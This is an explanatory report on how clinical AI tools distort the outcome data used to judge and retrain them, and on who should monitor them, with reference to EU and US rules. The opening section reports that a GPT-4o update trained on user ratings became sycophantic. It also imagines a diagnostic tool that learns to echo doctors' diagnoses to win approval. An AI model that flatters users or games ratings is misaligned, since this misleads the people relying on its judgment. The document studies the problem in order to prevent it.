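OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem. None of its pre-release tests covered sycophancy. It gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and use of the product with those of other users. The results were good, but this was hardly an independent check, because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' results instead, and later called that the wrong decision.

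OpenAI spent the two days after the release monitoring early use and internal signals, including users' feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users' feedback helped to expose a fault that users' ratings had probably helped to cause. People read the feedback and asked what it meant, whereas the ratings went into a training score.

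Afterwards, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testers and users' long-term satisfaction, and planned to let volunteers try some versions early. It still considers ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all.

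The same could happen to a diagnostic tool. If a manufacturer rewards the model whenever doctors agree with it, the model may learn to repeat the diagnosis that the doctor has already typed into the notes. Doctors would then override the tool less often and rate it more highly, even though it no longer gave them an independent second opinion.

### How a tool changes the outcomes used to judge it

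A manufacturer that distrusts users' opinions can train its tool on patient outcomes instead, but hospitals buy predictive tools to change those outcomes. Suppose a model estimates that each of 100 patients has a 40% risk of a serious event, such as a cardiac arrest. It raises an alert above 30%, so staff treat all 100. The treatment halves the risk, and 20 patients have the event instead of 40.

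The manufacturer then retrains the model on the hospital's records, in which only 20% of patients like these have the event. The new version estimates a 20% risk for each of the next 100 such patients. That is below the threshold, so the model issues no alerts, none of these patients gets the treatment, and 40 have the event.

| | Original version | Retrained once | Retrained again |
|---|---|---|---|
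| Risk the model predicts | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Alert at a 30% threshold | Yes | No | Yes |
| Events per 100 patients | 20 | 40 | 20 |

If the manufacturer retrains only on the latest records, as in the last column, the alerts return. A third round of retraining would remove them again.

The retrained model is correct that patients whom staff treat after an alert have a 20% risk. But to decide whom to treat, staff need to know the risk without treatment, and the records no longer contain it. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, attribute the problem to replacing a score that already guides treatment. The example deliberately uses an extreme case, in which staff treat these patients only because of the alert. If doctors would have recognised and treated half of them anyway, retraining would do less damage.

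A successful tool can look as if it has drifted even if nobody retrains it. In the example, the share of alerts that are correct falls from 40% to 20%. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated models whose true accuracy stayed constant. When a model's alerts raised the proportion of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the measured share of correct alerts was off by about 65%.

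A tool that harms patients can also appear to perform well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. The hospital uses a model to predict survival and treats only the patients predicted to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is treating the wrong patients. Suppose that six-month survival used to be 60% for slow-growing tumours and 40% for fast-growing ones, and that survival for fast-growing tumours falls to 25% without radiotherapy. The gap between the groups widens from 20 points to 35, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before.

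Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a rise or fall in accuracy does not by itself show whether a model is helping. An evaluator also has to know who received treatment before the model was introduced, who receives it now and what the treatment does.

Sometimes the tool determines whether anyone learns the outcome. If dermatologists biopsy only the moles that software flags, a cancer in an unflagged mole stays out of the data until it grows. Similarly, when a bank's fraud model blocks a payment, the bank can't observe whether the payment would have turned out to be legitimate.

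### Simulations of repeated updating

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) reports an early simulation of what happens when developers keep updating a model on data it has influenced. The simulation used records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, where roughly 10% of patients died. In the simulated loop, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors believe it and give only comfort care, and the patient dies. The false alarm is recorded as a correct prediction, so the next version of the model learns to predict death more often.

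In the most extreme version, doctors trusted every prediction. The model began by predicting death for 20% of the patients who would have survived. Of every 1,000 patients, 900 would have survived, so the model would be wrong about 180 of them, and the records would show 280 deaths instead of 100. A real hospital would surely notice its death rate nearly tripling, and Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis.

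The false-alarm rate rose with each update. In one experiment, it rose while the AUC, a common summary of accuracy, stayed level. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a patient who has the event than to one who doesn't, so it can stay the same when all the scores shift upwards together. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the rise in false alarms.

A statistical check detected the loop earlier when the model had been trained on more patients. With 100 original patients, the check detected it after 30 new patients, when the false-alarm rate had already risen from 20% to 46%. With 1,000, it did so after 20 new patients, before the rate had risen. Updating the model on all the data gathered so far did less harm than updating it on the newest data alone, and the rate rose more slowly when doctors sometimes trusted their own judgment over the model's.

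Leaving the model alone was not clearly safer than updating it. A model trained on the first two years of data and never updated did better than one updated every year on data the feedback loop had corrupted, but much worse than one updated every year on clean data. A later paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), still describes updates as essential for keeping up with changes in patients and policy.

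Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used data on 130,000 patients from two hospital systems to simulate the loop in the worked example, in which correct alerts prevent events. In one simulation, a model predicted deaths after admission to intensive care, and only 5% of its correct alerts saved the patient. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, the model retrained once correctly cleared 27% of survivors and falsely flagged the rest, compared with 44% correctly cleared by a model whose alerts had not affected outcomes.

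This loss is surprisingly large given how few deaths were prevented. Results varied widely between updates, and the average loss was smaller, with false alarms for 52% of survivors instead of 40%. The simulation also assumed that staff neglected 1% of the patients the model had correctly marked as low-risk, so prevented deaths may not explain the whole loss. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023) reports a relative loss of 9% to 39% in the published version of the study.

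Measurements from a tool in use suggest a smaller effect. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used CHARTwatch since 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. To help decide whether to retrain it, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, used surveys and patients' charts to study 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had already expected 36 of them, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. The researchers then modelled retraining under a range of conditions. In the conditions closest to CHARTwatch's, where alerts prevented about 10% of the bad outcomes they predicted, each round of retraining lowered the AUC by less than 2%.

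That is reassuring about a single update, but the losses add up. If each update lowered the AUC by nearly 2%, five updates would take a model from 0.80 to about 0.72. Colacci and colleagues measured how staff responded to real alerts but only simulated the retraining, so a hospital that retrained the live tool could get a different result.

### Asking what would have happened without the alert

Statisticians treat the missing information as a question of cause and effect. Each patient has two possible outcomes, one with treatment and one without, and the hospital sees only one. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. In the example used by Feng and colleagues, some of whom work at the FDA, a clinician sees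 the prediction and either books a follow-up appointment five days after discharge or doesn't. They argue that the hospital should judge the model's predictions separately for each choice, including what would have happened under that choice to patients who received the other one.

Giving extra weight to patients who received the less common choice can correct the estimate of risk without treatment. In the earlier example of 100 patients with a 40% risk, if staff treat 90 and leave ten untreated, 18 of the 90 have the event, as do four of the ten. A simple count gives 22%. But each of the ten had only a one in ten chance of going untreated, so each counts as ten patients. The four events become 40 out of 100, which restores the correct estimate of 40%.

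The estimate is also fragile. With only ten untreated patients, the plausible range for the true risk is about 12% to 74%. The calculation also requires the records to include every reason staff treated some patients and not others. If nurses left the ten untreated because they looked well, and nobody wrote that down, the estimate will be too low. And if staff trust the model enough to treat everyone it flags, which is more likely with a better model, there are no untreated patients to count.

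Feng and colleagues compared six monitoring methods, plus a naive one that ignored the effect of treatment. Each method keeps a running total of how far results fall short of a set standard and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. In the simulations, the model's predictions became less accurate after the 500th patient. The naive method was the quickest to raise an alarm when the change affected everyone, but partly because the model's apparent accuracy had already dropped when staff began acting on its predictions. In other simulations, it was among the slowest.

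The most sensitive of the other methods checked whether the model's predictions were too extreme for any group of patients. It raised an alarm if, for example, only 60% of patients with a predicted risk of 80% had the event. Randomly assigning patients to follow-up or no follow-up made detection faster in some simulations and slower in others, so a hospital might be able to monitor the model adequately with ordinary records.

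An alarm of this kind doesn't show how accurate the model still is. Ansari and colleagues therefore propose correcting the measured accuracy directly:

True share of correct alerts = measured share − (model's effect on the event rate ÷ share of patients flagged)

Suppose the 100 flagged patients come from a ward of 1,000. The alerts prevented 20 events, so the model's effect on the event rate is −0.02, and the share flagged is 0.10. The formula gives 0.20 − (−0.02 ÷ 0.10) = 0.40, which is correct. But the hospital can't observe the 20 prevented events, so it has to estimate their number from how many more patients now receive the treatment and how well the treatment works. If it estimated only ten, it would get 0.30 instead of 0.40. The method also allows only one prediction per patient, so it can't be used for a sepsis score that changes every hour.

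### Safeguards and what they cost

The most direct safeguard is to keep some patients' outcomes free of the tool's influence. Before release, a new tool can run in silent mode, with its alerts hidden, and *Artificial intelligence in context* recommends using this period to choose thresholds as well as check accuracy. But those results go out of date, so to keep measuring the model after release, a hospital would have to go on hiding alerts for a random group of patients.

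Hiding alerts can harm the patients concerned. Measuring a 40% risk to within ten percentage points requires hiding alerts for about 92 patients. If staff would have treated these patients only because of an alert, about 37 will have the event, and treatment would have prevented 18 of those. A hospital could hardly justify this harm once it knew the alerts worked. Hiding alerts is easier to justify when nobody yet knows whether the tool helps, as in Penda's randomised studies, or when the hospital can't train all its wards at once and some must wait anyway. The harm is also smaller if clinicians would have spotted many of the patients without alerts, as the Toronto survey suggests they sometimes do.

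A hospital can compromise by hiding alerts only for patients just above the threshold, who benefit least from treatment, but it then learns nothing new about those at highest risk. Researchers can also evaluate the tool with fewer patients. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens point out in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that evaluators usually discard the data from everyone who received the intervention, and they look for ways to use it.

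A second safeguard is to record what staff did after each alert. This takes staff time but puts nobody at risk, and every causal method needs it. The record doesn't solve the problem by itself. When Vaid and colleagues gave their model data on which patients had received treatment, or left those patients out of the training data, the false-alarm problem remained. Ansari and colleagues warn that adding treatment as an input can make matters worse, because doctors treat the sickest patients most and the model may therefore associate treatment with danger.

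Leaving out the wrong patients creates new errors. Colacci and colleagues tested removing everyone who had an alert but no event, because the alert might have prevented the event. In the worked example, that would remove 80 of the 100 flagged patients, leaving only the 20 who had the event, so a model trained only on these new records would learn that such patients always have it. Adam and colleagues got their best results by removing every patient the model had flagged, with or without an event. This avoids the distortion, but the model then learns about high-risk patients only from its original data.

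Biased ratings and edits need a different remedy. Experts can label a random sample of cases without seeing the tool's output or the user's response. Three specialists spending five minutes on each of 500 scans would need 125 hours in total. Expert labeling works well for brain bleeds, but experts can't tell whether a treated patient would otherwise have had a cardiac arrest.

A manufacturer can also keep an old version of the model unchanged and run it in silent mode beside each new version for comparison. In the worked example, the old version would still give the 100 patients a 40% risk while the retrained one gave them 20%. Before any of those patients came to harm, someone could ask why they were about to lose their alerts. This needs little more than computing power and a person to investigate. But the old version becomes less accurate over time, as did the model that Adam and colleagues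 never updated, and after a few years many disagreements between the versions will arise because the old one is wrong.

The last safeguard is to make updates small and easy to undo. Zhu (2026), in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, argues that tools that outline organs and tumours should not change after a single correction, because the correction may be wrong and its effects can spread to other parts of the image. He would let a tool apply a correction to later patients only if different readers would make the same one. He has not yet tested this proposal, and it would slow learning about rare diseases, where a second reader may be hard to find.

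Small releases limit the harm from a bad update but make the problem harder to notice. If the retrained model in the example first went to a hospital with ten such patients, about four would be expected to have the event instead of two. But four or more events in ten patients would happen by chance about one time in eight even if the risk were still 20%. Frequent small updates also burden users. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes "update opacity", the difficulty users have in understanding how an update has changed a tool. A radiologist who has learned that a detector misses thin bleeds may not know whether the new version still does.

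Restoring an old version of a tool doesn't undo the newer version's effects on patient records. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that predicted kidney injury in intensive care and prompted staff to prevent it, which also prevented some deaths. A second model, trained afterwards on the same hospital's records to predict deaths, was less accurate as a result. Switching off the first model would not have helped, because its effects stay in the records. Unless those records show which patients had an alert and what staff did about it, a developer who uses them years later can't tell a patient who was never in danger from one who survived because of the alert.

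## Who must collect feedback, and who must act on it?

A hospital that wants sound feedback must assign someone to sample cases, read complaints and record what staff did after each alert. Published guidance rarely specifies who should do this. *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation* (Evans, Bryant and colleagues, February 2026) covers 32 frameworks for tools that base their advice on patient data. None of the frameworks suggested involving health professionals in monitoring the tools after release.

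That is partly because only three of the 32 frameworks made any recommendation about surveillance. Seventeen were guides to reporting or appraising research, and their readers may have no part in running a tool. Evans and colleagues think clinicians could flag safety concerns from within the software. They warn that this would add to the reporting clinicians already do, and that the software's makers would still have to act on the concerns.

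Evidence from tools in use is scarce too. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* screened 628 papers and included 18, few of which followed a tool in routine care. Some of those few describe thorough work, including one project in which staff tracked patients who came back and investigated the causes of errors, and another in which they monitored users' feedback and technical failures. The review left out hospitals' internal reports and manufacturers' documents, so it can't show how many hospitals do such work without publishing it.

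In November 2026, Yesil (2026) wrote in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* that a review of 12 studies found nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians. The claim is hard to check because Yesil doesn't name the review. The title also overstates the finding, since a paper about building a tool may not mention how a hospital later supervised it. Even if one in five deployments had such a mechanism, a random sample of 12 would include none about 7% of the time.

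*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) calls unclear or neglected responsibilities of this kind an "accountability vacuum". Such a vacuum can exist even where laws apply. A hospital can have a safety committee, a national regulator and a contract with the manufacturer, and still have nobody whose job is to read the override log.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act divides the work between the deployer and the manufacturer, which the Act calls the "provider". Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include credit-scoring models and those AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale.

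| Article | Who has the duty | What the duty is | What it could mean for a bleed detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Manufacturer | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice faults, guard against automation bias, reject its output and stop it | Let radiologists reject a result, and tell them which bleeds the software often misses |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people with the authority to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs | Name a radiologist who can switch it off; keep the logs for at least six months |
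| 72 | Manufacturer | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | Obtain later diagnoses from hospitals and check the miss rate |

A hospital that has reason to think the system is dangerous must suspend it and tell the manufacturer and the authorities. For everyday disagreements with the system, the hospital only has to monitor it on the basis of the manufacturer's instructions and pass on information "where relevant", so the manufacturer might never learn that a radiologist corrected a missed bleed. Manufacturers could reduce that risk by using the instructions to request, for example, a monthly count of rejected results and the diagnoses that followed.

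None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The EU amended the Act through a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review. The amendment delayed the start date for stand-alone systems, such as credit-scoring models, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in medical devices and other regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. The law firm COBALT explains that technical standards, assessment systems and official guidance were still incomplete. EU device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products in use and report serious incidents, but it has no equivalent of the hospital's duties under Article 26.

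Some devices may stay outside the Act for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment also clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market. The Act's high-risk duties apply to those systems only if their makers significantly change the design. A manufacturer that keeps its detector's design could therefore avoid the new duties for years, while one that significantly redesigns its detector in response to radiologists' complaints would have to meet them. This could discourage manufacturers from acting on feedback, even though the law is meant to encourage monitoring.

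### What US rules require

US hospitals have fewer duties to pass on feedback. Under the FDA's rules, a hospital must tell both the agency and the manufacturer about a death that a device may have caused, and must tell the manufacturer about a serious injury that it may have caused. Reporting a malfunction is voluntary. If a radiologist spots a bleed that the software missed and the patient comes to no harm, the hospital doesn't have to tell anyone under these rules.

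A separate federal rule, HTI-1, dealt with recording feedback. It set conditions for certifying health-record software through ONC, the government's health technology office. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that certified software had to let users give feedback on decision support and export it in a form that other software could process. The export had to include the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date, the location and the user's feedback.

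With such an export, a hospital could see that one ward dismisses twice as many sepsis alerts as another. To find out whether the ward was right to dismiss them, the hospital would also need the patients' later diagnoses, the risk scores and the model version. The six items include none of these. The rule applied to software makers, so it didn't require hospitals to export the feedback or anyone to read it.

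ONC has since proposed cutting back its certification rules. The proposal, called HTI-5 and described in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would remove 34 of the 60 criteria and revise seven. One revision would drop "model cards", which describe how developers built and tested an AI model, from the decision-support criterion. Reed Smith, a law firm, reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Losing the cards could make feedback harder to interpret. For example, a nurse who suspects that an alert works badly for children would have more trouble finding out whether the developers had tested it on them.

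ONC has now issued the final version. Its *HTI-5 Final Rule* announces that ONC removed and revised requirements to reduce software makers' costs, but does not specify whether the feedback export requirement is among them. Summaries of the proposal do not list exports among the parts to drop, so the requirement may remain. A hospital that relies on it can check ONC's table of removed and revised criteria.

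### What patients, hospitals and manufacturers told the FDA

In September 2025, the FDA requested comment on monitoring AI devices. It received more than 100 responses, which differed sharply, according to MedTech Dive.

Manufacturers defended the existing quality rules, and AdvaMed added, correctly, that no single approach to monitoring suits every device. Specialists can recheck a bleed detector against the same scans, whereas a sepsis alert changes the outcomes used to judge it. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association also suggested that locked models may be low-risk enough to need no monitoring after release. This is much less convincing, because a locked detector can start missing bleeds when a hospital buys a new scanner.

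Hospitals and surgeons wanted more monitoring but thought manufacturers should do it. The American Hospital Association asked for monitoring requirements that increase with a device's risk, from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance. It wanted the FDA to focus on tools for diagnosis and treatment rather than clinical decision support or administrative software. How the FDA separated these categories would matter because decision-support tools such as Penda's AI Consult can also give harmful advice. The American College of Surgeons also favoured monitoring, but by vendors rather than surgeons or other clinicians.

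Patients asked for different measures of success. Andrea Downing, president of the patients' rights group the Light Collective, wrote that patients experience a device's mistakes as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their care has changed. Some are distressed when software contradicts what they know about their own bodies. She wanted evaluations to count these burdens. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist with a chronic illness, wanted patients to be told how AI affects decisions about their care and when a model changes.

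Patients' feedback would include information that clinicians' feedback misses. If a doctor accepts a false alarm and orders a needless biopsy, the log records only that the doctor accepted the alarm. The patient could report the biopsy and the weeks of worry, but she can't connect them to the tool if she doesn't know that the hospital used one. A hospital that wants patients' feedback would have to tell them about its AI tools first, and then pay someone to read complaints that may often be about something else.

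The dispute has since extended to generative AI. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports on responses to an FDA proposal about such devices in October 2026. Provider groups wanted technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it. This argument is strong for testing before release, when the maker has the model and the hospital doesn't, but weaker afterwards, when the hospital knows what staff typed into the tool, what they did with its answer and what happened to the patient.

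The American Medical Association (AMA) proposed a broader division in November. Its issue brief assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The AMA objects to making physicians the barrier between AI and patient harm when others control much of a tool's development and deployment. Toro-Tobon and colleagues raised a similar objection to "clinician in the loop" rules. The AMA's division also places some of the burden on hospitals, which the provider groups' position on generative AI does not.

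Most of these groups would give the extra work to someone else. Their arguments may still be right, but that depends on who can find faults in the AI tools.

### Local faults and widespread faults

Hospitals and manufacturers are good at finding different faults. Suppose 200 hospitals use a detector that normally misses 8% of bleeds. Each hospital checks all 60 bleeds it sees in a year, and the manufacturer checks 1,000, five from each hospital. The table shows roughly how many misses a single hospital and the manufacturer would each expect to find.

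| What goes wrong | Misses at an affected hospital, of 60 bleeds | Misses in the manufacturer's sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 80 |
| The miss rate rises to 12% everywhere | 7 | 120 |
| The miss rate rises to 20% at one hospital | 12 | 81 |

A hospital would probably overlook the widespread fault, because even a detector working normally would miss seven or more of 60 bleeds about one year in five. The manufacturer would find it easily. When only one hospital has the problem, its misses more than double, but the manufacturer's total hardly changes. The manufacturer could compare hospitals, but it would need many more than five bleeds from each.

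Hospitals and manufacturers also each hold information the other needs. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that the "black box" nature of many AI systems makes flaws harder for hospitals to identify. This is a good reason to have manufacturers, who understand the models, look for the cause of a fault. But a hospital can count missed bleeds without understanding the model, by comparing the software's answers with later diagnoses. The manufacturer can't count them unless hospitals send it those diagnoses, which contracts and privacy rules have to allow. Even a law that made manufacturers fully responsible for monitoring would need to give hospitals some duty to supply data.

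Sometimes neither side finds the problem. Agyei examines an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future costs as a stand-in for illness, but less money was typically spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with patients' actual health at one large hospital and calculated that correcting the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor looking at one patient's score had little chance of noticing the bias, and the algorithm was predicting costs much as its makers intended. The case is a good argument for letting independent researchers see the data as well.

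### Small hospitals and the cost of monitoring

The American Hospital Association says that some hospitals, particularly rural ones, may lack the staff or resources to keep monitoring AI tools. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites one study in which hospitals differed substantially in how they evaluated and monitored AI, and another in which British hospitals struggled with staffing, contracts, incompatible systems and linking their data.

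More staff would help only up to a point, because small hospitals also see too few cases to judge a detector from their own results. In a rural hospital with ten bleeds a year, a normal detector would miss about one, and a detector with a 20% miss rate would miss about two. But the normal detector would also miss two or more in about 19% of years, so even the most diligent radiologist would struggle to tell them apart. Such a hospital needs other hospitals' results, regardless of who collects the feedback.

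Sharing the work also takes much less time. If a radiologist spends five minutes on each scan, rereading 299 scans every quarter takes about 100 hours a year. If 200 hospitals each did this for one detector, they would spend about 20,000 hours a year. A shared audit of 299 scans each quarter, drawn from all the hospitals, would take only about 100 hours a year and would be just as likely as one hospital's own audit to find an error that occurs equally often everywhere. It could easily miss a local fault, but hospitals can run some local checks without rereading scans, such as tracking the share of scans the software flags each week. If that share falls from 12% to 5% after a change of scanner, someone should look into it.

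Manufacturers would probably raise prices to recover the cost of a shared audit. A small hospital might still be better off, since it would pay part of the cost of one large audit instead of the full cost of a small one from which it could learn very little. But the manufacturer would be checking its own product, which is a reason to have someone independent do the audit.

### ECRI's work with the FDA

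One candidate is ECRI, a US nonprofit that evaluates the safety of medical technology. On 18 November 2026, its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said the FDA had contracted ECRI to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build the framework, which would measure how devices perform over time where clinicians use them.

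Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals. The hospitals will help build the framework, so the list of data they will collect is presumably still undecided. The hospitals that volunteer may already have good data and spare staff, in which case ECRI could end up with a method that rural hospitals can't use.

ECRI's network for reporting device problems now covers AI and has begun to receive reports about it. If one detector drew thirty reports and another drew ten, the first would not necessarily be worse, since ten times as many hospitals might use it. The new framework could make it possible to compare failure rates if hospitals recorded how often they used each device as well as how often it failed.

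Schabacker also wants hospitals to decide, before they introduce a tool, who has the authority to act. According to Health Data Management, someone has to be responsible for overriding an output immediately, someone for suspending the tool across a unit, and someone for deciding that it is safe to use again. A nurse who notices a fault at night may be able to ignore one alert but not know who can switch the alerts off. Hospitals may also forget to plan how to bring a suspended tool back into use. Without an agreed test, they might restore it simply because the vendor says the problem is fixed, or leave it off because nobody wants to take responsibility for approving it.

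### How liability changes the incentives

An organisation that pays for harm has a strong reason to prevent it. If a fault in a detector cost each of 200 hospitals $5,000 a year in compensation, and finding the cause cost $50,000, a hospital acting alone would need ten years to recover that money. A manufacturer liable for the full $1 million a year would recover it in less than three weeks. This supports the provider groups' argument where the fault lies in the model.

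The argument for manufacturer liability doesn't support making manufacturers pay for everything. If a hospital sends the detector the wrong images or ignores a warning about a certain scanner, the hospital can prevent the harm most cheaply. It would have less reason to do so if the manufacturer always paid. The AMA's idea of separate responsibilities fits these cases better, though the AMA has an interest in the outcome. Its position on federal AI policy calls liability a continuing top issue for physicians.

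Even when each party has separate responsibilities, it can be hard to decide who is responsible for a single injury. Suppose the software misses a thin bleed, a hurried radiologist agrees with it, and the hospital had set a target of 20 scans an hour. The software's maker, the radiologist and the hospital could each plausibly blame the other two. A record of the software's version, the radiologist's response and the time spent on the scan would help a court divide the responsibility. Liability therefore gives each of them a reason to want good records when they expect those records to favour them.

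Fear of liability can also discourage feedback. If 12 nurses report the same fault before a patient dies, their reports could help the family's lawyers show that the hospital knew about it. Some managers may decide it is safer not to ask for reports. US law already keeps some of the safety information that hospitals send to registered patient safety organisations from being used in lawsuits, and lawmakers could make clear that this protection covers feedback on AI. But injured patients could then lose evidence they need. The law could reduce that problem by protecting what the nurses wrote, but not the hospital's record of when it learned of the fault and what it did.

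### Evidence that would decide between the proposals

Nobody yet knows how much harm any of these arrangements would prevent, partly because there is so little evidence on how AI devices affect patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Only three had been studied for outcomes such as death, illness or return to hospital. The search may have missed trials that didn't clearly identify the product, but even ten times as many would leave most devices untested in this way.

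*Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that trials of the monitoring itself are also largely missing. Researchers could run one without putting patients at risk. They would randomly assign hospitals to monitor their own tools, leave monitoring to the manufacturers, or send their data to a shared body such as ECRI. Each hospital would run a copy of one tool in silent mode, with a fault that the researchers had added, such as missing thin bleeds on one scanner. The people monitoring the tools would see the copy's results alongside those of the real tools, without knowing which tool was faulty.

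The researchers would count the faults each group found within 90 days, the false alarms it raised and the hours it spent. They would also check whether reports reached someone with authority to suspend the tool. The trial would need about 42 hospitals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if one group found 40% of the faults and the other found 70%. It would need more if one manufacturer's team monitored many of the hospitals, because a weakness in that team would affect all of them. Some faults should appear at only one hospital and others at many. The trial should also include enough small hospitals to report their results separately.

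If the shared body found more faults at small hospitals and no fewer at large ones, that would be a good reason to fund it with public money. If manufacturers found widespread faults but missed local ones, hospitals could not rely on manufacturers alone to find faults. The results would not settle who should compensate an injured patient, since that is partly a question of fairness.

Researchers could run a cheaper study sooner by following 500 pieces of feedback from when clinicians submit them, and recording who reads each one, who decides what to do and how long any change takes. If most of the feedback is never passed on by the hospital's IT help desk, a new duty on manufacturers to analyse feedback would make little difference until hospitals started sending it to them.
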